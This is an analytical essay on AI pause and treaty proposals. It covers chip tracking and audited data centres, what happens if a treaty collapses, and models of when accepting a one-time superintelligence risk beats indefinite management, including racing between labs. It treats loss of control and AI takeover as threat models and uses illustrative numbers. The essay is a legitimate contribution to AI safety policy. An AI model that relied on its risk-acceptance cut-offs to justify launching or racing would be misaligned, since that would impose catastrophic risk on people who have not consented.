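In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when models match the top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor speaking only for himself, explains how the deal would work. Only a few companies design or manufacture AI chips, so the two governments can track every new chip. They also find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly from sales records and the size of large data centres, and move them to sites that both sides audit. Until 2035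 they let models improve up to a ceiling that they raise together.

Plan A sets a deadline partly because compute needs will keep falling. Once a university could train a dangerous model on its own hardware, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few machines. Stopping all progress in chips and algorithms might require authoritarian measures, so the plan aims to finish before compute needs fall that far. The remaining 1.5 percent of chips set another deadline. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

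That calculation seems to hold only if algorithms improve much more slowly in secret than they have in public. If the compute needed for a training run kept falling tenfold a year, then in less than two years 1.5 percent of the original chips could handle a run that once needed all of them. But a secret project would have few researchers and no newer models to copy, so much slower progress is plausible.

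In the scenario, large numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres during the pause. The pause ends when people are confident they have AI systems they can trust with decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. The plan is weakest if nobody is confident by 2040. Under the post's plan, the AI systems could take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if necessary, but only after people have found systems they can trust. If they haven't, the pause still has a deadline because of the hidden chips and falling compute needs.

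| | Scher and colleagues | Barnett and Scher | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | Unlimited, potentially decades | Years, decades or centuries | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 |
| Response to falling compute needs | Adjustable limits, monitoring of small clusters, research bans | An open research question | Control of nearly all chips, and an end to the pause before small machines are enough |
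| What ends it | A years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement on methods, controls on misuse, and a cautious global project | Justified confidence that further development won't cause a catastrophe | AI systems that people trust enough to hand over key powers |

All three proposals use a pause to prepare for a later and safer step, so none is strictly a plan for indefinite management. MIRI's draft includes a possible path that ends with safely creating superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher suggest an international scientific project that would slowly develop advanced AI during the halt. The three proposals differ mainly on whether a deadline is more dangerous than a long wait.

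MIRI argues against a deadline because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and governments can always end a long pause early. The case for a deadline is that long pauses fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the plan rejects a permanent pause because such a pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and because the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed.

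### Should the world keep building chips during a pause?

The proposals also differ on chips. MIRI's draft bans research into better AI chips and lets the council limit how many chips companies make each year, which would slow the clock in Gan's model. Plan A lets the chip supply grow enormously, because extra compute helps safety research and the economy.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that letting compute grow during a pause makes a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. Under Plan A, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back improvements in software. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all those chips at once to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes the resulting takeoff in AI capabilities five times as fast. A takeoff that would last a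 year without the extra compute would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also gain enough compute during the pause to start one.

Software methods would accumulate too. Companies could keep studying new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using the forbidden ones immediately.

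Plan A relies on a threat to prevent this. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival country to keep working. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, and probably much of its economy, since the plan also places factories and robots within reach of attack. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would therefore stop countries from enforcing the deal.

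MIRI's draft treaty relies more on making withdrawal hard. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. This would work only if the country cooperated or the others forced it to.

Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. Governments could easily switch to building more chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Although this approach would make a collapse of the treaty less dangerous, it may make cheating more dangerous. Better software can leak to secret projects, which would then need less compute. With the supply of chips fixed, a hidden stock would also be a larger share of the total than under Plan A.

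### What if the treaty collapses?

A treaty of unlimited duration can still end. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed one banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019. *Introducing Plan A* contrasts the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades, with the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years.

Suppose a treaty holds the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year while it lasts, has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, and leaves a risk of 5 percent a year afterward. Nobody has measured these numbers. The last column shows the yearly risk that a planner today should expect at each date if no catastrophe has happened by then.

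| Years after signing (illustration) | Chance of a catastrophe so far | Expected hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% a year |
| 10 | 7% | 1.2% a year |
| 20 | 19% | 1.7% a year |
| 50 | 58% | 2.5% a year |

If the treaty could never collapse, the chance of a catastrophe within fifty years would be only 5 percent. The yearly risk is constant while the treaty lasts, but the expected yearly risk rises over time because the treaty is more likely to have ended. The expected risk is the relevant figure for anyone planning to rely on the treaty for decades.

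The result also depends on conditions when the treaty ends. If stockpiled chips and unused algorithms raised the yearly risk to 20 percent after the treaty collapsed, the chance of a catastrophe within twenty years would be 37 percent instead of 19 percent.

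## How large a one-time risk is worth taking to end a rising one?

In the example of a treaty that might collapse, people faced a 58 percent chance of catastrophe within fifty years. A one-time exit with a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would have been safer over that period, provided it otherwise ended the danger. The exit sounds more reckless mainly because all of its risk comes at once.

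To compare the two options in general, suppose people must take the exit now or never. (In practice they could also wait for a safer exit, which turns the question into one about timing.) Let x be the probability that the exit causes a catastrophe, and assume that it otherwise ends the hazard completely. The chance of reaching year T without a catastrophe is then 1 − x with the exit and exp(−H(T)) with indefinite management, where H(T) is the cumulative hazard up to year T. The exit gives the better chance if

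x < 1 − exp(−H(T)).

The right-hand side is the chance of a catastrophe by year T under management. So the largest one-time risk worth taking equals the total risk it would remove.

The table applies this rule to the three example paths, which all start at a hazard of 1 percent a year.

| How far ahead people plan (illustration) | Cut-off if the hazard stays constant | If it doubles every ten years | If it halves every ten years |
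|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| 30 years | 26% | 64% | 12% |
| 100 years | 63% | over 99.9% | 13% |
| Forever | 100% | 100% | 13% |

Someone who plans only five years ahead should accept about the same one-time risk on every path. For someone who plans thirty years ahead, a rising yearly risk more than doubles the acceptable one-time risk, compared with a constant yearly risk. The average time until a catastrophe is 100 years on the constant path and about 25 years on the doubling path.

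People don't know which path they are on, so they should average the cut-offs, weighting each by how likely they think its path is. If all three paths are equally likely, the cut-off at thirty years is 34 percent.

An exit could also fail harmlessly, for example because the new system is too weak to end the danger. If such a failure leaves the hazard unchanged, the rule still holds, but x becomes the chance of catastrophe divided by the combined chance of success and catastrophe. An attempt with a 30 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 60 percent chance of changing nothing has an x of 25 percent, which is just low enough to justify the attempt on the constant path at thirty years.

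### Does a rising hazard matter in the very long run?

Someone who cares only about the very long run has no more reason to take the one-time risk when the yearly hazard is rising than when it is constant. In both cases, a catastrophe is certain eventually if the hazard never ends, so taking any exit with some chance of success is better than never taking one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) cites a minimalist model by Binder (2021) that weighs state risk, which accumulates for as long as people wait, against transition risk, the one-time risk of building superintelligence. In a model of this kind, if the yearly risk of waiting never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, people should eventually build superintelligence, however dangerous that is.

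Even if a managed hazard keeps falling, a catastrophe is certain if the hazard's total over all future time is infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology raises the hazard in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while better policies and tools multiply it by a factor proportional to (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2), so its total is finite only if k is less than 1.

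Suppose that t is measured in decades and the hazard starts at 1 percent a year.

| Growth of the danger, k (illustration) | Hazard after 50 years | Chance that a catastrophe ever happens | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% a year | 18% | Never |
| 1 | 0.17% a year | 100% | About 10,000 years |
| 1.5 | 0.41% a year | 100% | About 190 years |

The hazard falls every year in all three cases, but humanity has a chance of surviving forever only in the first. Someone who values only the very long run should therefore accept a one-time risk of 18 percent to end the hazard in the first case, and any risk short of certainty in the other two. For anyone with a shorter horizon, the second case is much closer to the first than to the third.

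The long-run conclusion is less extreme because nobody can be sure that the total hazard will be infinite. Suppose someone gives the halving path a 10 percent chance and otherwise expects a constant or doubling hazard. The chance of surviving forever under management is then 10 percent of 87 percent, or about 9 percent, so the cut-off is 91 percent. If they give the halving path a 50 percent chance, the cut-off is 57 percent. A long-run planner's decision therefore depends much more on whether the hazard can eventually fall towards zero than on whether it will rise over the next thirty years.

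Whether the yearly risk is constant or rising still matters to people alive today and to anyone planning for a limited period. It also affects when to take the one-time risk that would end it.

### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom considers the choice for people alive today, who will die of something else if AI doesn't kill them. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With superintelligence, he assumes medicine could permanently reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

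If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the cut-off is 98.6 percent. If success adds only 20 years instead, for example because ageing proves hard to cure, it is 33 percent.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison to Russian roulette. In his example, a patient with heart disease faces a small daily risk of death that gradually increases. But his calculation uses a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch, nearly all of it from ordinary mortality.

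The next table adds the three example hazards to this death rate, to show how much the risk from AI matters to the result.

| AI hazard without an exit (illustration) | Life expectancy without an exit | Cut-off if success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years | If success gives 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years | 97.1% | 33% | 0% |
| Halving every ten years | 36 years | 97.4% | 40% | 10% |
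| Constant at 1% a year | 29 years | 98.0% | 52% | 29% |
| Doubling every ten years | 18 years | 98.7% | 71% | 56% |

When success gives people 1,400 years of life, even a rapidly rising AI hazard moves the cut-off by less than two percentage points. The 97 percent figure reflects how much life people would gain from a cure for ageing, and it would hold even if managing AI were perfectly safe. When success only removes the AI hazard and people still die of old age, the cut-off depends entirely on that hazard, so a rising hazard gives a very different cut-off from a constant one.

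The result also depends on how people value distant years. Bostrom points out that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He represents this reluctance with a standard formula from economics and a typical value from health research. Doing so would lower the 97 percent only to about 93 percent.

Discounting has a much larger effect. If people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before it, Bostrom's assumptions give a cut-off of about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which makes the present look worse than it is. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent a year, or 170,000 people a day, because deaths are concentrated in old age. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, the cut-off with discounting would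 be about 28 percent.

People of different ages would also disagree. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 10 years left would gain from a risk below 67 percent, while a person with 60 years left would gain only from a risk below 25 percent. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. He thinks giving extra weight to a society's worst-off members, as many theories of social welfare recommend, favours launching sooner.

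### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive now. In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the risk in his formula could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore treats a 50 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would think the chance of extinction was worse, because the death of half the population would leave about four billion people to rebuild and have children.

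The effect of counting future generations depends on how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard halves every ten years, the cut-off falls from 97 percent to about 13 percent, because a failed exit would probably destroy a future that was going to be safe. If the hazard is constant or rising, the long-run rule allows more risk than Bostrom's calculation. The objection therefore supports caution only if people can make indefinite management safe in the long run, or can wait for a safer exit.

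Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He guesses that an average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This isn't a survey result, but it is plausible. Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the website LessWrong, where critics mentioned that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an early launch.

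It is hard to know how much people value humanity's survival beyond their own lives and families. One critic in the discussion argued that people care strongly about humanity's future, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Even a modest concern for the future could greatly reduce the acceptable risk for people who expect management to succeed.

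Neither life expectancy nor the long-run rule settles who may take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects everyone, but he argues that AI companies still need democratic consent from voters who understand the danger. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests that the consent of a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide about surgery and still want an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company that relied on the calculation to justify launching superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people.

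Other critics on LessWrong said that some failures might be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used the AI to dominate everyone else forever. If a failed exit were as bad as 1,400 years of life would be good, the cut-off would fall from 97 to 49 percent. Several people also suggested that ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. If it raised life expectancy to 400 years, the cut-off would be 71 percent. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it better to launch later, but noted that this progress has been slow so far.

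Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on existing people a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets him disown policies readers may take from the paper. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. He told his critics that he wouldn't endorse this focus all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view. The 97 percent figure therefore follows from one narrow way of valuing outcomes, and it would be a mistake to cite it as Bostrom's estimate of an acceptable risk.

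### What if a successful exit leaves some risk?

So far, success has meant that the hazard ends completely. If a successful exit instead leaves a constant hazard of r a year, the chance of reaching year T is (1 − x) × exp(−rT), and the rule becomes

x < 1 − exp(rT − H(T)).

The table shows the cut-offs at thirty years.

| Hazard left after success (illustration) | Constant path | Doubling path | Halving path |
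|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 64% | 12% |
| 0.1% a year | 24% | 62% | 9% |
| 0.5% a year | 14% | 58% | Not worth any risk |
| 1% a year | Not worth any risk | 51% | Not worth any risk |

A small hazard that remains after an exit matters most when management was going to work anyway. On the halving path, over 144 years, an exit that leaves a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would be no better than management, even if the exit were certain to succeed. Over a longer period it would be worse, because the hazard under management keeps falling while the hazard after the exit stays at 0.1 percent a year.

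Someone who values only the very long run has no reason to take the one-time risk if a constant yearly risk would remain afterward, because a catastrophe would then be certain eventually either way, and success could only postpone it. They therefore need evidence that a successful system would keep the yearly risk falling indefinitely, which is a much stronger requirement than being aligned at launch.

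Bostrom's calculation is much less sensitive to this problem, because his figure for the death rate after success can include a remaining AI hazard. Suppose the hazard is constant at 1 percent a year, and a successful exit cures ageing but doesn't reduce the hazard. The cure alone would raise life expectancy from 29 to 93 years, so people who wanted only to live longer would accept a risk of up to 69 percent to get it.

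### What if other actors keep their capabilities?

A successful exit might also fail to constrain actors who already have dangerous capabilities. People who have downloaded an open-weight model would keep their copies, and a government might not let another country's superintelligence search its data centres. Even a perfectly aligned system might refuse to use force against these actors. In Gan's model of two countries, the total risk rose from 7 to 79 percent when the exit failed to constrain the second country.

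In the mildest case, shown in the last row of the table above, the exit stops dangerous capabilities from spreading further but leaves the present hazard of 1 percent a year. The exit would not be worth any risk on the constant path, because the hazard there does not grow. On the doubling path, it would still be worth a risk of up to 51 percent over a thirty-year horizon.

Success would be worth less if the remaining actors kept multiplying. Suppose it removes nine tenths of the hazard on the doubling path, and the last tenth continues to double every ten years. After 33 years, the hazard would be back at 1 percent a year. The cut-off for a thirty-year horizon would still be 60 percent, only slightly lower than for a complete exit, but it is that high mainly because management would go so badly. Even after a success, the chance of lasting a hundred years would be less than one in a million,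 and the average time until a catastrophe would rise only from 25 to 54 years.

The exit might also remove the wrong part of the hazard. In the earlier illustration with separate causes, the hazard from misuse grew, the hazard from loss of control shrank, and the hazard from war stayed the same. Over fifty years, an exit that ended all three would be worth a one-time risk of 66 percent. If it ended only loss of control, which was the largest hazard at the start, it would be worth a risk of just 8 percent.

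Reaching a safe state might take several gambles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model, because the risks add up. After 35 releases with a 2 percent risk each, the chance of catastrophe would reach 51 percent. On the constant path, the 26 percent cut-off at thirty years would allow only fourteen such releases, even if they all happened immediately and the last one ended the hazard.

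## How does a rising risk change the best time to leave?

People can often wait to leave, and the exit may get safer while they do, because researchers keep learning how to align powerful systems. A now-or-never choice leaves this out because it treats the exit's risk as fixed. If the exit does get safer, each year of waiting adds a year of hazard but makes leaving less risky. A rising hazard makes each year of waiting more dangerous, so the best time to leave comes earlier, though not necessarily now.

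### When to stop waiting

Binder's model of when to build superintelligence gives a simple rule. Let s(t) be the chance that an exit taken at time t succeeds, and H(t) the cumulative hazard up to then. The overall chance of success is

W(t) = exp(−H(t)) × s(t).

If people wait a little longer, their chance of surviving until they leave falls at a proportional rate equal to the current hazard, h. The exit's chance of success, s, grows at a proportional rate of s′/s, where s′ is the yearly gain in s. So people should wait while s′/s is greater than h, and leave when the two are equal.

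If the exit's risk x falls at a steady rate r, then s′/s = r × x/(1 − x), and the two sides are equal when

x = h/(h + r).

In Binder's example, the exit's risk falls by 10 percent a year and the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, so the best time to leave is when the exit's risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If a successful exit would leave some hazard behind, leaving sooner avoids less risk, and the rule compares s′/s with the difference between the hazards before and after the exit.

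The rule uses only the current hazard, so two people who disagree about the hazard in 2050 can still agree that waiting one more year is worthwhile. The exception is when the benefit of waiting is about to jump, for example because a breakthrough in safety research is close. It can then be right to wait through a year that looks too dangerous by itself.

### Seventeen years or nine

Suppose the exit's risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. The table shows the best leaving date for four hazard paths. The last path is the earlier diffusion example, in which the hazard starts at 0.05 percent a year but grows by 73 percent a year as more actors obtain the capability.

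| Hazard (illustration) | Best time to leave | Exit risk at that time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% a year | 17 years | 9% | 77% |
| Starts at 1%, grows at 10% a year | 9 years | 20% | 69% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every ten years | 53 years | 0.3% | 87% |
| Starts at 0.05%, grows by 73% a year | 7.5 years | 24% | 72% |

If people assume a constant hazard and leave after 17 years, but the hazard actually grows at 10 percent a year, their chance of success is 58 percent instead of 69. Leaving at once gives 50 percent, so in this example ignoring the rise is a serious mistake, but leaving immediately because of it is worse.

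The opposite error does less harm. Someone who expects a rising hazard and leaves after nine years gets 73 percent instead of 77 if the hazard is actually constant. Someone who thinks both paths are equally likely and must fix a date in advance should choose about year 11, which is closer to nine than to 17. They would do better still to replace the fixed date with a rule based on whether the hazard seems to be rising.

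In the diffusion example, the hazard's growth matters far more than its starting level. If the hazard had stayed at 0.05 percent, the best plan would have been to wait 46 years. With the hazard growing 73 percent a year, almost no world would survive that wait.

On the halving path, never leaving gives an 86.6 percent chance of success, and leaving at the best time raises it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

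The speed of safety research affects the best date to leave less when the hazard is rising than when it is constant. With the hazard growing at 10 percent a year, the best wait is between eight and nine and a half years whether the exit's risk falls at 5, 10 or 20 percent a year. Under a constant hazard, the same three rates give waits of 22, 17 and 12 years. With the rising hazard, the exit's risk at departure is 32 percent if it falls at 5 percent a year and 10 percent if it falls at 20 percent a year.

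### Bostrom's short pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to people alive today. If nobody dies after a successful launch, its formula reduces to Binder's rule, with the ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent a year replacing the hazard. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a best wait of about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. These numbers are similar to those in the rising-hazard example because the hazard in that example reaches 2.5 percent a year at the best time to leave.

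Bostrom then adds a 3 percent discount rate, a life twice as good after success, and some reluctance to gamble. The wait is 8.4 years, almost the same as before. It is shorter if safety improves much faster or much more slowly. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year, the wait is 3.6 years, because the safety work is soon done. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the wait is 4.4 years, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

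Bostrom points out that a steady rate of progress is unrealistic. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Progress speeds up once they can study the system itself and use it to help with the work, then slows as the easy problems run out. In his main scenarios, therefore, once the system exists, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then 25 percent a year for a year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

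In these scenarios the best plan is usually to build the system and then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it. If people can also control how soon they build it, Bostrom often recommends building it faster and then pausing, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case the system is five years away, safety improves by 10 percent a year until then, and the launch risk starts at 50 percent. The best plan is to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and study it for 4.1 years before launching.

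He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### What if the world gets more dangerous during the pause?

Bostrom writes that systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons, control swarms of drones or help to start a major war. They might also improve medicine, but new treatments need trials and time to reach most of the world. He concludes that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall.

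*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause for two cases, one where the yearly death rate doubles to 1 in 20 and one where it falls to 1 in 1,400. The table shows the results if the system already exists.

| Launch risk at the start | Best pause with the usual death rate | If the death rate doubles | If it falls to 1 in 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
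| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5 years | 24.7 years |

Bostrom calls the effect of doubling the death rate "fairly modest" and adds that a greater rise in danger would have a larger effect. At a launch risk of 50 percent, doubling has no effect, partly because of the assumed phases. Safety progress suddenly slows after 1.3 years, so the benefit of waiting drops more than fivefold, and doubling the death rate isn't enough to move the best date away from that point. At a launch risk of 80 percent, the best pause runs into the slow phase, and doubling the death rate shortens it by more than half.

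Another limit of Bostrom's test is that the death rate jumps once and then stays constant instead of continuing to rise. This hardly matters over a pause of 1.3 years, because a hazard growing at 10 percent a year would rise by only about 14 percent. Over ten years, it would reach about 2.7 times its starting level. His result is therefore good evidence that a moderately rising hazard does little to change a short pause, but it is poor evidence about plans to wait for decades.

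### Is a rising risk a reason to hurry?

The argument for leaving soon is that management gets more dangerous every year. Binder's rule partly supports this. In the main example, the rising hazard moves the best date to leave from year 17 to year 9. But if leaving now carries a 50 percent risk, and safety research keeps cutting that risk by 10 percent a year, the hazard would already have to be 10 percent a year to justify leaving immediately.

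Gan applies a similar test to a single AI lab, and relates it to Binder's and Bostrom's models. A month's pause adds a month of exposure to the current model, but the safety knowledge gained in that month reduces all the hazard still ahead. The net saving is

v = m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start of Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause saves about 0.117 of cumulative hazard. The saving shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative after 15.9 months, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

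Gan's calculation leaves out danger from anyone else. Including it would make a pause less valuable, since every milestone after the pause arrives later. But the outside hazard at the end of development would have to be nearly 12 percent a month to cancel the benefit of a short pause at the start. When the exit carries a 75 percent risk, as here, almost any plausible rise in the outside hazard is a weak reason to skip safety work. This conclusion depends mostly on the scenario's high risk and productive safety research.

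Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause because they differ on how much researchers can learn from weaker models. Gan finds that if this knowledge fully carries over to stronger models, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. The best start moves to month 9.2 only if half the early knowledge also becomes useless, and the pause then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on a burst of progress once the real system is available.

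### Does faster development shorten the danger?

Another way to hurry is to speed up development so that a safe exit becomes available sooner. The best formal argument for this is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that faster progress can't raise the total risk if the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology.

Suppose the system needed for an exit is ten years away. The hazard starts at 1 percent a year and grows by 10 percent each year, and the exit's risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent each year. Doubling the pace of development brings the exit forward to year five.

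| Pace of development (illustration) | Chance of reaching the exit | Exit risk | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 18% | 69% |
| Doubled, with no effect on the hazard or safety research | 94% | 30% | 65% |
| Doubled, and the hazard grows twice as fast | 92% | 30% | 64% |
| Doubled, and both the hazard and safety research speed up | 92% | 18% | 75% |

Speeding up helps only in the last row, where safety improves with technology. If safety depends on calendar time, because people need years to run experiments, write standards and build institutions, then speeding up makes things worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that in this case faster technology can eliminate a world's chance of surviving forever. They also note that speeding up doesn't help if each new technology carries a separate, fixed risk, since the total risk stays the same and only arrives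 sooner.

The third row is more realistic for diffusion because open-weight models have followed the frontier with a lag of roughly half a year, so a faster frontier also means faster improvement in what everyone can download. The extra hazard lowers the overall chance of success by only about one percentage point here because the exit comes so soon. The drop is much larger if people rush to build the system and then find that they can't safely use it. If they need another five years of safety work while the hazard keeps growing at the doubled rate, the overall chance of success falls to 59 percent, ten points lower than at the normal pace.

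The faster plan would no longer do worse if 1.3 years with the finished system cut its risk as quickly as Bostrom assumes. Rushing and then pausing would give 74 percent, compared with 73 percent for the normal pace followed by the same pause. On these numbers, the pause matters much more than the pace.

A developer also has to be able to maintain the pause. Bostrom writes that it's unclear who currently leads and that any lead is only a few months. A developer with a lead of that size could pause for 3.6 months. To pause for 1.3 years, it would probably need its rivals to pause too, or several less scrupulous developers would have the same system by the time it launched.

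### Racing makes the exit more dangerous

As AI spreads, more developers could attempt the exit and more people could misuse existing systems. Competition among more developers may stop the exit's risk from falling, because those who fear losing the race spend less money or time on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much danger the extra speed adds in a model of three competing labs. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its compute for safety and chooses how much to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three, while a commercial prize probably goes to one that arrives early. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5.

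A lab in this race accepts another month's delay only if waiting cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it causes, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the three labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.25 points.

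| Labs and rules in Gan's scenario | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumed the speed of the three-lab race and chose the strength of the contest to produce it, and the 75 percent risk is again the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent. The comparison between the race and a common rule is more informative than the risk levels, because competition accounts for most of the danger in both versions. A common rule that could delay arrival by no more than 12 months would reduce the risk much less, from 75 to 47 percent.

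In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the market.

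Fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow competing firms and states much. Dziuda, one of the economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about states. The shared loss cancels out when each state compares its options, leaving the fear of coming second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

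Binder's rule shows how this happens even when actors do the arithmetic honestly. An actor that cares mainly about its own survival will use the hazard to itself, which is higher than the hazard to humanity. At a safety rate of 10 percent a year, a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent justifies an exit risk of 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept an exit risk of 9 percent. A company that sees a 20 percent yearly chance of losing everything to a competitor would accept 67 percent.

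Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. If a technique lowered the exit's risk from 15 to 5 percent, the government would then launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. But without the technique, the government would eventually have launched at 9 percent, so publication does harm only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first.

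### Would the rivals come anyway?

Racing can be a reason either to hurry or to wait. If hurrying provokes rivals to hurry too, leaving becomes riskier. In the main example with a rising hazard, leaving after nine years at a 20 percent risk is better than leaving after 17 years. But if the rush raised the risk of leaving at year nine above 33 percent, the slower plan would be better.

The conclusion reverses if rivals will arrive whatever the leader does. In Gan's scenario, the arrival of a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. If a leader expects more rivals every year, leaving becomes more dangerous the longer it waits, so under Binder's rule it should leave now unless somebody can stop the newcomers. This is the strongest case for leaving quickly, and also the easiest for a company to convince itself of.

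The models differ on how rivals respond. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly will lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's scenario, when one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only partly, cutting the share of their compute spent on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

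*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too late instead of rushing, because each would like to learn from the others' experiments. This reason to wait seems plausible for ordinary accidents, where firms can learn from a rival's failure. It would do little to delay an exit, because nobody would be left to learn from a failed one.

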